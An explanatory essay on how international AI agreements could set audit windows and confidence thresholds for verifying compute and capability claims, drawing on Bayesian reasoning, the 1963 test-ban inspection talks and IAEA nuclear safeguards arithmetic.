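# Fixed audit windows and confidence thresholds for verifying AI compute and capability claims

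## What is being verified, for how long and how surely

Verification, in arms control and in proposed rules on artificial intelligence, means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe it as giving one party greater confidence that another follows the rules, typically by detecting violations. Negotiators can leave open how much confidence is enough and by what date, or they can specify both in the agreement. If they specify both, the agreement has an audit window, which is the period inspectors have to gather evidence before they must report, and a confidence target, which is the degree of certainty their finding must reach.

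Suppose two states agree to declare any large AI training run before starting it, and inspectors have 90 days to show "with 95% confidence" that neither state has an undeclared run. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through a similar agreement between the United States and China. He asks how large an undeclared run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly, but leaves all three questions open. The 95% and the 90 days are answers to the last two. Whether they are good answers depends on what the inspectors have to check, and "no undeclared training run" combines several claims.

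### Training runs, chips and evaluations

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the code that uses them. In training, computers find these weights by passing enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusting the weights slightly each time, over thousands or millions of rounds. Anyone who has the weights can then run the model, which developers call inference, or copy it like any other file.

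The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Policy papers usually measure hardware against Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, and convert other chips into H100-equivalents. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, a thousand H100s would need about three months for a run of R1's size, and ten thousand about nine days.

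Chips in such numbers need a data center, a building with the power, cooling and cabling to run them together. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts of electricity. Most proposals for AI agreements rest on chips because of this bulk. Chips are also physical, countable and made in few factories, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, TSMC alone makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips.

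It is easier to verify that a chip exists than to verify what it is doing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants an international halt to the race toward superhuman AI, has published a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's report. MIRI's *Summary* points out that most chips that run AI can also train it, so an owner who claims to do only inference needs to prove it.

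A capability evaluation tests what a finished model can do. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how often it succeeds. They mostly observe its behavior from the outside because, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, current techniques for reading a model's inner workings are too weak to verify those workings reliably to another party.

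### Four claims

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checks on declared uses of chips, evaluation results, unreported uses of known data centers, and hidden data centers. For setting windows and targets, it works better to combine the two checks on known chips and to list the count of declared chips separately, since Scher and Thiergart treat locating chips as its own goal. The four resulting claims follow, with invented examples.

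If a company reports having 40,000 H100s at one site, inspectors can test the claim by visiting the site, counting the chips, looking for signs of tampering and installing cameras to detect any later removals. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could start immediately, provided the state or company being inspected lets the inspectors in.

The same company states that it used those chips in the spring to answer customers' questions and not to train anything. Counting chips can't verify this claim, because it concerns what declared chips did. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, the data center keeps a register of its chips' work, inspectors rerun part of that work on hardware both sides trust, and the company then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes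 devices that tap the data center's network, with both sides supplying computers for the reruns. Much of this equipment still has to be built. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that rules on data-center AI could be verifiable in a few years if states make a serious effort.

To test a state's claim that it has no AI chips outside its declared data centers, inspectors must search for chips that do not exist if the state is honest. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect much of the remainder to be traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Identifying a chip's owner also does not establish where the chip is.

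Finally, a developer states that its new model cannot carry out an attack on a power grid without expert help. Inspectors can test this claim only if they have the right model, since a dishonest developer could hand over a weaker one. They also need tests good enough to bring out what the model can do, and MIRI says that in 2026 capabilities still outpace the evaluators. Uppsala University's (2026) comparison with chemical weapons adds that an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical inspector checks whether a substance is present.

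Verifying the promise in the 90-day case requires verifying all of the first three claims. If the chip count is wrong, the register of past work is false, or a hidden second site exists, an undeclared run may have taken place. The claims also depend on each other. Under Shavit's plan for checking chip use, inspectors examine a random sample of an owner's chips, which is worth little if the list they sample from omits the chips used for an undeclared run. The promise does not cover capability, although capability is usually the reason for making it. Baker and colleagues warn that even robust proof that a run stayed below a given number of operations does not show that the limit addresses the danger that worried the negotiators.

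### Why fix the numbers beforehand

The most tangible reason to fix an audit window and a confidence threshold is cost. Shavit wants to catch a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end with 90% probability. Special firmware would make each chip log traces of its work at random moments, and inspectors would read the logs of randomly chosen chips. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP hidden among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates that this would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. At a thousand chips per inspector, that means 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, in 2021.

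With such a formula, negotiators can see how many more staff extra certainty requires. Raising the confidence level from 90% to 95% increases the staff needed to about 300, and 99% requires about 460. These figures hold only if the other inputs stay the same. Koopmanschap and Barten's count of 20.2 million chips is already twice the stock that Shavit assumed, and twice as many chips of the same speed would need roughly twice as many inspections.

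Fixed terms also protect the inspected party from unequal treatment. If every audit has the same 90 days and the same confidence target, inspectors cannot search a rival for a year and clear an ally in a week. In Shavit's scheme, the burden is also proportional to the number of chips owned. To catch a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would examine 771 chips a year from an owner of 100,000 H100s and 77,200 from an owner of 10 million, about 0.77% of the stock in both cases.

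Another worry is that the standard of proof will keep rising. In early 1963, during negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests, Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Daley, who retells the episode, stresses that these figures reflected how much doubt each government would accept and did not come from seismologists. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required on-site inspections. Daley expects the same contest over AI, with opponents treating every conceivable evasion as proof that nothing is verifiable, in "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

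A number in the text makes that move harder after signature but does not prevent it beforehand, and it may give opponents a convenient figure to fight over. In 1963, the gap between three and seven was a real difference, though not the only one.

Lastly, a closing date forces a decision. Without one, inspectors with a doubtful result can keep asking for more time, and the inspected party can keep putting off handing over missing records. A closing date also limits how much the inspected state reveals. Daley points out that anyone who monitors chips may also learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. A government may tolerate that for 90 days but refuse an open-ended visit.

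Despite these attractions, no AI proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to state both an audit window and a numerical confidence target. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate the measures and compute limits of eight proposals. Four of the eight would ban training above a set size, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, but the tables contain neither an audit window nor a confidence figure. Scher and colleagues, whose draft US–China agreement is among the eight, want each party to be able to verify compliance "to their satisfaction". *Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 post about another possible US–China deal, reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, but this figure doesn't measure how sure anyone could be that a given state is hiding none. Shavit's 30 days and 90% are still the closest to a full pair, though he chose them for a worked example, not as treaty terms.

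### The argument in four premises

Predictable costs and a firm date make fixed terms convenient. They do not yet show that a government should believe the result. For that, the case has to run roughly as follows:

1. Evidence grows steadily with the time inspectors spend.
2. The thing they examine stays the same during the audit and for as long as anyone relies on the finding.
3. The inspected party cannot exploit the schedule.
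4. The confidence target reflects the harm that a missed violation would do.

If all four premises hold, a passed audit justifies the other state in acting as though the inspected party has kept its word. The argument must be made separately for each of the four claims, because a premise that is safe for counting chips in a hall may be untenable for judging a model.

Evidence accumulates most predictably under random sampling. If one batch of inspected chips leaves a 10% chance of missing the forbidden run, a second batch of the same size reduces that to 1% and a third to 0.1%. Confidence therefore rises at a known rate over time, as long as inspectors can check the same number of chips each week. But every batch must have a real chance of including a chip used in the run. If the run took place at a site that none of the inspectors' methods can reach, they will know no more about it on day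 90 than on day one.

Older treaties could assume with little risk that the thing being inspected would stay the same. Uppsala University observes that the 1997 inspection protocols for chemical weapons still largely hold because the weapons have not fundamentally changed, while AI capabilities move in cycles of 6 to 24 months. A 90-day audit takes up between an eighth and a half of such a cycle. Even a fixed FLOP limit permits more capability over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace it falls by about a quarter in 90 days, so a run small enough to be harmless at the start of an audit carries slightly more risk by the end.

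Anyone who knows the schedule can abuse it. Shavit has the chips save their snapshots at random moments because an owner who knew when one was due could swap in fake weights just before it. He also worries about owners who put off installing the logging firmware until shortly before an inspection. A state that knows the first and last day of an audit can avoid the whole audit by finishing the work it wants to hide before the audit starts or delaying that work until it ends.

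Whether 95% confidence is strict enough depends on how much harm a missed violation could do. Shavit is not very worried about violations that exceed the limit by less than a factor of two, because a model's performance improves only slowly with extra computation. Scher and colleagues fear that superhuman AI could lead to human extinction, so they would presumably find a 5% chance of missing the decisive run unacceptable.

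The length of the window also affects whether inspectors can prevent harm. A regime that detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning". Ten thousand H100s could finish a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in nine days, so a state could start one after the inspectors arrive, complete it and copy the weights abroad with most of the 90 days left.

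## What a confidence target can mean

In the 90-day example, inspectors must show "with 95% confidence" that neither state has an undeclared training run. "95% confidence" can mean at least five things, and an audit can reach 95% on one while doing badly on another.

### Five readings of 95%

Engineers who design inspection schemes usually use a confidence target to mean detection probability, so a 95% target means that the audit has a 95% chance of raising an alarm if a violation exists. This probability depends on the size of the violation. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, inspectors check 300 of them at random, and checking a chip always reveals whether it was used in a forbidden run. If the run used 100 chips, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If it used ten chips, the chance is 26%, and if it used a single chip, 3%. A treaty that requires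 "95% detection" must therefore specify the size of violation to be detected, because otherwise inspectors can always meet the target by assuming a large enough violation.

Seismologists who worked on a nuclear test ban in the 1950s tied their confidence to the size of the explosion. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, they agreed that a sufficient network of stations would identify at least 90% of five-kiloton disturbances, but that identifying one-kiloton explosions would require unusually favorable conditions. Work on AI is vaguer; in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want warning signs to be "early and reliable" but don't quantify either term. They caution that estimating a data center's computation from its energy use may catch only large violations.

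A statistician may instead mean that the false-alarm rate is 5%, so an honest party has a 95% chance of a clean result. A low false-alarm rate protects the inspected party, but it doesn't measure the chance of catching a cheat, because inspectors could avoid all false alarms by inspecting nothing.

Most politicians would probably take a 95% confidence target to mean that, given the evidence, there is a 95% chance the state has kept its promise. A government deciding whether to trust a rival wants to know this probability of compliance, but an audit can't supply it without a starting estimate of that probability from another source.

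The 95% could also belong to a confidence interval around a measurement. Suppose inspectors use power records to estimate that a data center performed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with a 95% interval from 7 × 10²⁴ to 11 × 10²⁴. If they used the same method repeatedly, 95% of the intervals it produced would contain the true value. If the legal limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, this result is consistent with both a legal run and an illegal one. The estimate also leaves out any chips on an unmetered power line. Evaluators put similar intervals around a model's test scores.

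Accountants express certainty in words. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, or IAASB, recognizes two levels of assurance for claims other than past financial statements. For "reasonable" assurance, according to the *2009 Auditing Handbook* (2009), the auditor must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The auditor then states the conclusion positively, for instance that a company's account of its chip use is correct. "Limited" assurance tolerates more risk, and the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest the account is wrong. A tutor's answer in OpenTuition's *Reasonable and limited assurance engagement* (2016) gives the example of a cash-flow forecast, which no auditor can certify as right because it depends on future events. An auditor who made only a few checks can truthfully report finding nothing, so a reader needs to know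 what the checks were. Because "acceptably low" is not a percentage, the parties to a treaty that called for "reasonable assurance" would be left to argue about what it required.

### From an alarm to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects detection probability and false-alarm rate to the probability of compliance. Let *p* be the starting estimate that a violation exists, *d* the detection probability and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then:

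Chance of a violation after an alarm = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Chance of a violation after no alarm = (1 − *d*)*p* / ((1 − *d*)*p* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*))

Suppose auditors inspect 1,000 parties, 100 of which are cheating. The audits detect 90% of the cheats and raise false alarms against 5% of the honest parties. They therefore flag 90 cheats and 45 honest parties, leaving ten cheats and 855 honest parties unflagged. About 67% of the 135 flagged parties are cheating, compared with about 1.2% of the 865 unflagged parties.

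If half of the parties are cheating, the same audits give 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, so an alarm means a 95% chance of violation. But 50 of the 525 clean results now come from cheating parties, so a party with a clean result has a 9.5% chance of having violated the agreement.

| Starting chance of a violation | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
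| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

The quality of the inspection is the same in every row. At a starting estimate of 10%, an alarm justifies further investigation, but there is still a one-in-three chance that the accused party is innocent. At 50%, an alarm is nearly conclusive, while a clean result is only mildly reassuring.

Now suppose the treaty requires a 95% probability of compliance. After a clean audit, a government that initially saw a 10% chance of a violation is 98.8% sure of compliance and accepts the result, while one that started at 50% is only 90.5% sure and rejects it. To satisfy the second government at the same false-alarm rate, the inspectors would have to raise their detection probability from 90% to 95%. A government that started at 4% would already be 96% sure of compliance, so it would meet the target without any audit.

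The audit's own contribution is easier to see in odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by 18 (90% divided by 5%), and silence divides them by 9.5 (95% divided by 10%), whatever the starting estimate was.

### Who sets the starting estimate

Rival governments can argue productively about the 18 and the 9.5 because both factors depend on instruments and sampling plans that the governments can test. One side can stage violations in an exercise and count how often the other side's inspectors find them. Wasil and colleagues recommend this kind of red-teaming, in which people play the adversary and try to evade the checks.

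No such exercise can settle the starting estimate of how likely a violation is. The inspected state will insist on a figure near zero, while its rival will cite past bad faith and insist on a high one. If a joint inspectorate picks the figure, it publicly rates a member's honesty before examining anything. Using the same figure for every member would avoid insulting any one of them, but the resulting "probability of compliance" may not match what any government believes.

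The estimate also depends on the audit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Ben Harack and co-authors, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) describes a "covert adversary", who follows the rules only when breaking them would risk getting caught. Such a state is more likely to cheat under a lax audit than under a strict one. A 10% estimate that was sensible when inspectors caught 90% of violations may be far too low if budget cuts reduce that share to 40%.

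Agreements therefore tend to specify methods: which sites inspectors may enter, what instruments they may bring and how many visits they may make. Some inspectorates also plan for a set detection probability, as the IAEA does for given amounts of nuclear material. Each government can then apply its own starting estimate in private. This keeps that estimate, the number most likely to offend, out of the treaty, but two governments may read the same clean report and reach opposite conclusions.

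### Three inspections or seven

Even agreeing on methods can be hard, as the United States and the Soviet Union found in their nuclear test-ban talks. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake. In 1958, scientists from eight countries estimated that between 20 and 100 continental earthquakes a year would look the same as deep five-kiloton explosions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* Inspectors would have to visit some of these sites, but the two governments could not agree on how many.

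Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records how many inspections each side proposed. In August 1960, the Soviet Union offered three a year, while the United States suggested 20. In November 1961, the Soviet Union withdrew its offer to allow any inspections. By February 1963, the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union was again talking about two or three.

At one stage the United States used a formula to set the number of inspections it requested. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, recounts asking the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, for one inspection for every five unidentified events in November 1962, when Dean led the US delegation. That meant 12 a year if Soviet scientists were right that there were no more than 60 such events, and as many as 20 if the higher American count was correct. In the same conversation Dean came down to eight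 or ten, citing American research on detection. Kuznetsov rejected any scientific ratio. When Dean asked him for evidence that seismographs alone were enough, he answered that this would only prolong the discussions. Dean also thought that three inspections would in effect be one, because Washington could never risk having none left and would agonize over each use.

The offer of two or three may have rested on a misunderstanding. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 to accept an "offer" of two to four inspections that Dean denied making.

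The figure was just as loose inside the US government. William Foster, the head of the disarmament agency, told CIA director John McCone on February 6, 1963 that the official position was ten inspections but that he would accept six, according to McCone's note of the talk (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum for the File*, 1963). Twelve days later, defense secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy that there were about 60 suspicious events a year and that six, or eight to ten, inspections would be enough "to foreclose a significant test" (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum for the Record, February 19*, 1963).

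This result is hard to get from the arithmetic. If one of 60 suspicious events is a bomb and inspectors choose at random, seven inspections have a 12% chance of including it and three have a 5% chance. A 90% chance would take 54 inspections. Foster hoped that intelligence could rule out up to half of the suspicious events, but even with only 25 left, seven inspections would have a 28% chance of including the bomb.

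Picking the right event is only one of four steps to which McNamara had assigned probabilities: instruments register the test, inspectors select it from the other events, the area they search contains the site, and they find the evidence once they are there. The overall chance is the product of the four probabilities. In *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, Smith put that chance at 1 in 100 for five inspections on fairly conservative assumptions, and 3 in 100 for six on fairly liberal ones. He doubted that either figure would convince the American public.

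Supporters of a low number of inspections responded by considering a larger violation. Foster conceded that the Soviets could probably hide one small test, or a few, but expected a militarily meaningful series to be detected. A series does improve the odds of detection. With five tests among the 60 events, seven random inspections have a 47% chance of including at least one, and three have a 23% chance. But McCone believed that the Soviets could spread a series over several locations, escape detection and learn something useful.

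Smith recognized that if Foster was right that secret tests could not alter the military balance, the United States did not need inspections, and the Soviets were right that the demand for them was more political than technical. He wrote that the main American objective had been to establish the "principle of inspection", and that a poor system would set a poor precedent.

The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on July 15, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. This ended any hope of a ban on underground tests.

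Daley's political reading of the two numbers, in War on the Rocks, fits these documents well, except that research on detection helped lower the American figure. Dean gave no reason why one event in five was the right share to inspect, and the Soviet figure was about the same in 1963 as in 1960.

### The cost of each error

A politically chosen confidence threshold can still be based on the harm that wrong decisions would cause. A government that relies on an audit might trust a state that is cheating or accuse one that is honest. If it considers misplaced trust *M* times as harmful as a false accusation, it can minimize expected harm by treating the other state as compliant only while the probability of a violation is below 1/(1 + *M*).

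A target of 95% probability of compliance tolerates a 5% chance of violation, which corresponds to an *M* of 19, while a 99% target corresponds to an *M* of 99. The clean audit that left a 1.2% chance of violation passes at 95% and narrowly fails at 99%. Negotiators can therefore ask anyone who proposes 95% whether a missed training run would really be only 19 times as bad as a false accusation. If it would be 10,000 times as bad, a government that starts with a 10% estimate of the chance of violation would need a detection probability above 99.9%, and it may be wiser to drop the agreement or change what it bans.

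States have behaved roughly as this reasoning suggests. Harack and his co-authors note that governments held out for decades on the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to it only once they had solved verification. Governments accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously.

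Weighing the consequences of errors doesn't remove political disagreement. Foster and McCone worked for the same president and still disagreed about what the Soviets could gain from hidden tests. But weapons scientists could help answer that question, whereas no expert could have told Kennedy why seven inspections was right and three was wrong. The harm from false alarms deserves the same scrutiny. The seismologists had expected perhaps 100 demands for inspections a year, and the Soviets saw every visit as a chance for espionage.

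### Proving a negative

Harack and his co-authors leave the required level of certainty to negotiators and offer no percentage. They observe that no agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles came fairly close, after years of negotiation and with a tight focus on one kind of weapon. Secretary of State George Shultz still testified in 1988 that there was no such thing as "absolute, 100 percent verification", only enough layers of checks to do the job. For AI hardware, Harack's team expects that states could adjust certainty fairly precisely by adding or tightening checks, but would have to trade it against time, money and security risks. They expect much less certainty from rules on what researchers may do, because oversight of people does not scale in the same way.

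They also ask how worried a state's rival should be if a foolproof system covers 80% of the state's computing hardware but not the other 20%. They answer that it depends on why the rival wanted the agreement. A state that meant to cheat would use the uncovered chips, so by Bayes' rule a clean result leaves the rival's initial estimate of the chance of cheating unchanged.

This follows from what Harack and his co-authors call an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to show that it lacks one, it may have to supply a great deal of varied evidence. The same asymmetry applies to hidden sites. If inspectors walk into a secret data center, that settles the question, with almost no chance of a false alarm. If they find nothing, the odds of a violation fall, but how far depends on how likely their search was to detect a hidden site.

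Inspectors partly make up for this by starting from a state's declarations, which are limited in number and specific, while also searching for omissions. Computing power is also finite, so the more of a state's chips inspectors can account for, the smaller any undeclared run can be. Secret chip production would make this limit unreliable, although the Oxford team points out that money and engineers committed to known factories are not available for hidden ones.

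## How nuclear safeguards set the two numbers

The standard agreement between the IAEA and a country without nuclear weapons commits the agency to "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use to make a bomb, or for purposes unknown. The agreement gives no figure for "timely" or "significant". Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that the agency referred the problem to an advisory group of technical experts, who worked on it for several years. In 1977 they proposed values for the amount of material, the time allowed for detecting its loss, the detection probability and the false-alarm rate. They described these values as provisional guidelines for planning and judging inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on that basis.

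The agreement does cap routine inspections at a reactor or a sealed store at 50 person-days a year, according to the 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*. Governments thus wrote a limit on inspectors' work into law, but left the agency to decide in its planning documents how sure inspectors should be.

### How much material, and how soon

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235. Less enriched uranium needs more processing before it can be used in a bomb, so its threshold is higher, at 75 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about ten tonnes of natural uranium. All these amounts allow for material lost during processing.

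To decide how quickly it must detect a loss, the agency estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the stolen material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It assumes that the state already has the workshops, that its staff have practiced on dummy parts, and that the rest of the bomb is built and tested. The estimate excludes the time needed to move the material to the workshop and to assemble the weapon.

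The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary states that the delay between a diversion and its detection should roughly match the conversion time. The agency sets its timeliness goal for each material accordingly. The quantities and conversion times below are the same in both editions, and the goals come from the 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
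| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in compounds or unused fuel | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in fuel that has been in a reactor | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Less enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, likewise traces the goals to the minimum time needed to make a bomb, not to how long inspectors would like to have. If inspectors cannot check a plutonium store within a month, they need more staff or better instruments, because a longer deadline would leave enough time to make a bomb. An AI agreement designed this way would base its audit window on how long a forbidden training run takes.

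Unlike the 90-day window in the AI example, the timeliness goal recurs. It determines how often inspectors return to a site, so that a large theft cannot go unnoticed for longer than the goal. Inspectors could not meet a one-month goal by reading reports, because the IAEA explains that the standard agreement gives a state until 30 days after the end of the month in which its stock changed to report the change. A shipment on March 1 may therefore not appear in a report until April 30. By then, a state that started with plutonium metal could have had its bomb parts for seven weeks.

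### How sure inspectors must be

The IAEA commonly plans inspections using three detection probabilities: 20% (low), 50% (medium) and 90% (high). At a store of fresh reactor fuel, for example, inspectors might count every item and test a random sample large enough to have a 50% chance of finding one with most of its material missing.

The agency also picks the false-alarm rate before it runs a test. The usual ceiling in the IAEA's 2001 glossary was 5%, while the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. Every alarm requires an investigation. If all its member states were honest, an agency that tested 200 sets of accounts a year could expect to investigate ten false alarms at 5% and two at 1%.

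Neither figure is a probability of compliance, and the standard agreement doesn't require one. Cochran's excerpts from the agreement show that an inspection's technical conclusion gives the amount of material unaccounted for at a given site over a given period, with the limits of accuracy. A government that reads "10 kg, plus or minus 160" still has to decide what that implies about the inspected state's honesty.

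### The material balance

Inspectors arrive at that statement by bookkeeping. Over the period between two stocktakings they calculate:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 590 kg. According to its records, it should have 600 kg left, so 10 kg is unaccounted for, which is more than a significant quantity.

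Whether a nonzero amount of material unaccounted for is alarming depends on the kind of plant. A reactor holds its uranium in numbered fuel assemblies that inspectors can count, so the amount should be zero. A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel to extract the plutonium, which then moves through tanks and pipes as a liquid or powder. Every measurement of it has a small error. Some plutonium also sticks to the equipment, and the operator has to estimate that part with models that are less accurate than ordinary measurements. The IAEA therefore expects a nonzero result at such a plant. The result can even be negative, which means the plant measured more plutonium than its records account for.

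In the 1970s the agency established how large these errors normally are. The standard error of a balance is about 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 0.5% at a plant that makes plutonium fuel, 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25% at a separate waste store.

One percent of 8,000 kg is 80 kg. If nobody steals anything, and the errors follow the usual bell curve, the yearly result will fall within 80 kg of zero about two years in three. To keep false alarms at 5%, inspectors can raise an alarm only when more than 132 kg is unaccounted for, which is 1.645 times the standard error. But a thief who takes exactly 132 kg has an even chance of escaping, because the measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 90% chance of detection the loss has to be larger by another 1.28 standard errors, or 103 kg:

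Smallest loss detectable with 90% probability = (1.645 + 1.282) × 80 kg ≈ 234 kg

That is about 29 significant quantities. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% raises it to 289 kg, or 36 significant quantities.

The chance of detecting a theft of 8 kg in this plant is about 6%, barely more than the 5% chance of an alarm when nothing is missing. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of such a theft by only 1.2, and the absence of one reduces them by about 1%. To detect 8 kg with 90% probability, the operator would have to reduce the standard error from 80 kg to 2.7 kg, or 0.034% of annual plutonium throughput. If the standard error stayed at 1% of throughput, only a plant handling less than about 270 kg a year could reach that probability.

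A thief can exploit these errors in two ways. The thief can keep accurate books and hope that inspectors attribute the gap to measurement error, or falsify the books, for example by recording a half-empty container as full. With falsified books, the balance comes to zero, and inspectors can discover the theft only by measuring containers themselves. The IAEA also watches for operators who overstate how much plutonium left with the waste, because if nobody checks that figure, they can use it to make the balance come to any value they like.

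### Sudden and slow theft

Closing the balance every month instead of every year makes a theft within a single month easier to detect. In the example plant, about 667 kg passes through each month, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg. Ignoring the errors in the extra stocktakings, such a theft becomes detectable at about 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities instead of 29, still with 5% false alarms and 90% detection. The alarm can also sound up to eleven months earlier.

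The extra tests also produce more false alarms. Twelve independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, give a plant with no theft a 46% chance of at least one false alarm during the year. To reduce that chance to 5%, inspectors have to set a stricter threshold, which raises the smallest detectable theft to about 26 kg, still much less than without the extra tests.

Monthly tests help much less against someone who steals slowly. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a significant quantity is taken at once, from protracted diversion, in which small amounts add up to a significant quantity. Someone who takes 8 kg over a year removes 0.67 kg a month. This is a tenth of the monthly error, just as 8 kg is a tenth of the yearly error, so each monthly test is as unlikely to detect the theft as the yearly test was.

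Inspectors can add up the twelve results, but how much this helps depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors differ from one measurement to the next and partly cancel. If all the errors were random, the total for the year would have a standard error of 23 kg and inspectors could detect a loss of about 68 kg, still more than eight significant quantities. Systematic errors stay the same over a series of measurements, so repeating the measurement doesn't reduce them. If a badly calibrated inlet meter is off by the same 1% every month, the errors add up to 80 kg and the smallest detectable loss is 234 kg again. A thief who removes 6.7 kg every month will have 80 kg after a year, enough for ten bombs by the agency's measure. The accounts will look the same as those of a plant where nothing was stolen but the inlet meter reads 1% too high.

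Evidence grows steadily with the time inspectors spend only while the errors are independent. Once the remaining uncertainty comes from a shared bias, another month of measurements adds hardly any information, and inspectors do better to recalibrate the meter.

The agency therefore uses different checks for sudden and slow theft. Inspectors visit between stocktakings to detect a sudden loss. To detect slow losses, analysts test the full balance, add up the results of successive periods and look for trends.

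### Seals, cameras and design checks

Since accounting can't detect the loss of 8 kg at a large plant, inspectors also try to make it hard to remove material unseen. They seal containers after measuring the contents, and if a seal is intact at the next visit, they don't need to measure again. Some seals contain a circuit that records every opening. Cameras record when no inspector is present, and radiation detectors at doorways register material that passes through. Where measuring again would be difficult, the IAEA normally uses two such systems together, in case one fails.

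Seals work best on items that stay in place. A broken seal or a gap in the video doesn't prove theft, so the agency measures the material to check whether any is missing. If the material is a tank of solution, this measurement is subject to the errors described above.

Before a plant opens, inspectors compare the building with the design the state submitted, and they repeat the check periodically until the plant is decommissioned. An undeclared pipe would let plutonium leave without passing any of the instruments, and more accounting would not correct for that.

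Since the 1990s, inspectors have also wiped surfaces with cloth and analyzed the particles collected. At an enrichment plant that claims to make only low-enriched uranium, even specks of highly enriched uranium reveal that the claim is false. Cochran, generally a severe critic, quotes the physicist Marvin Miller's view that this technique has "improved dramatically" the agency's ability to detect cheating at such a plant.

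No single detection probability covers all these measures. In the 2001 edition, the IAEA applied its 90% and 20% levels to material accounting, where it could calculate them. A camera may add more to a government's confidence than another hundred measurements, but nobody can calculate its contribution with a formula as simple as the one for a material balance.

### Are the numbers too lax?

Critics have pointed out the problem with large plants for decades. *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing And The Problems Of Safeguarding*, a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that enough material for a weapon could leave a federal reprocessing plant and "go undetected for a long time". Miller, then at MIT, concluded in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.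 The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) made the same criticism about "many bombs' worth" of material. The project was campaigning against the spread of such plants, but the material-balance arithmetic supports its claim here.

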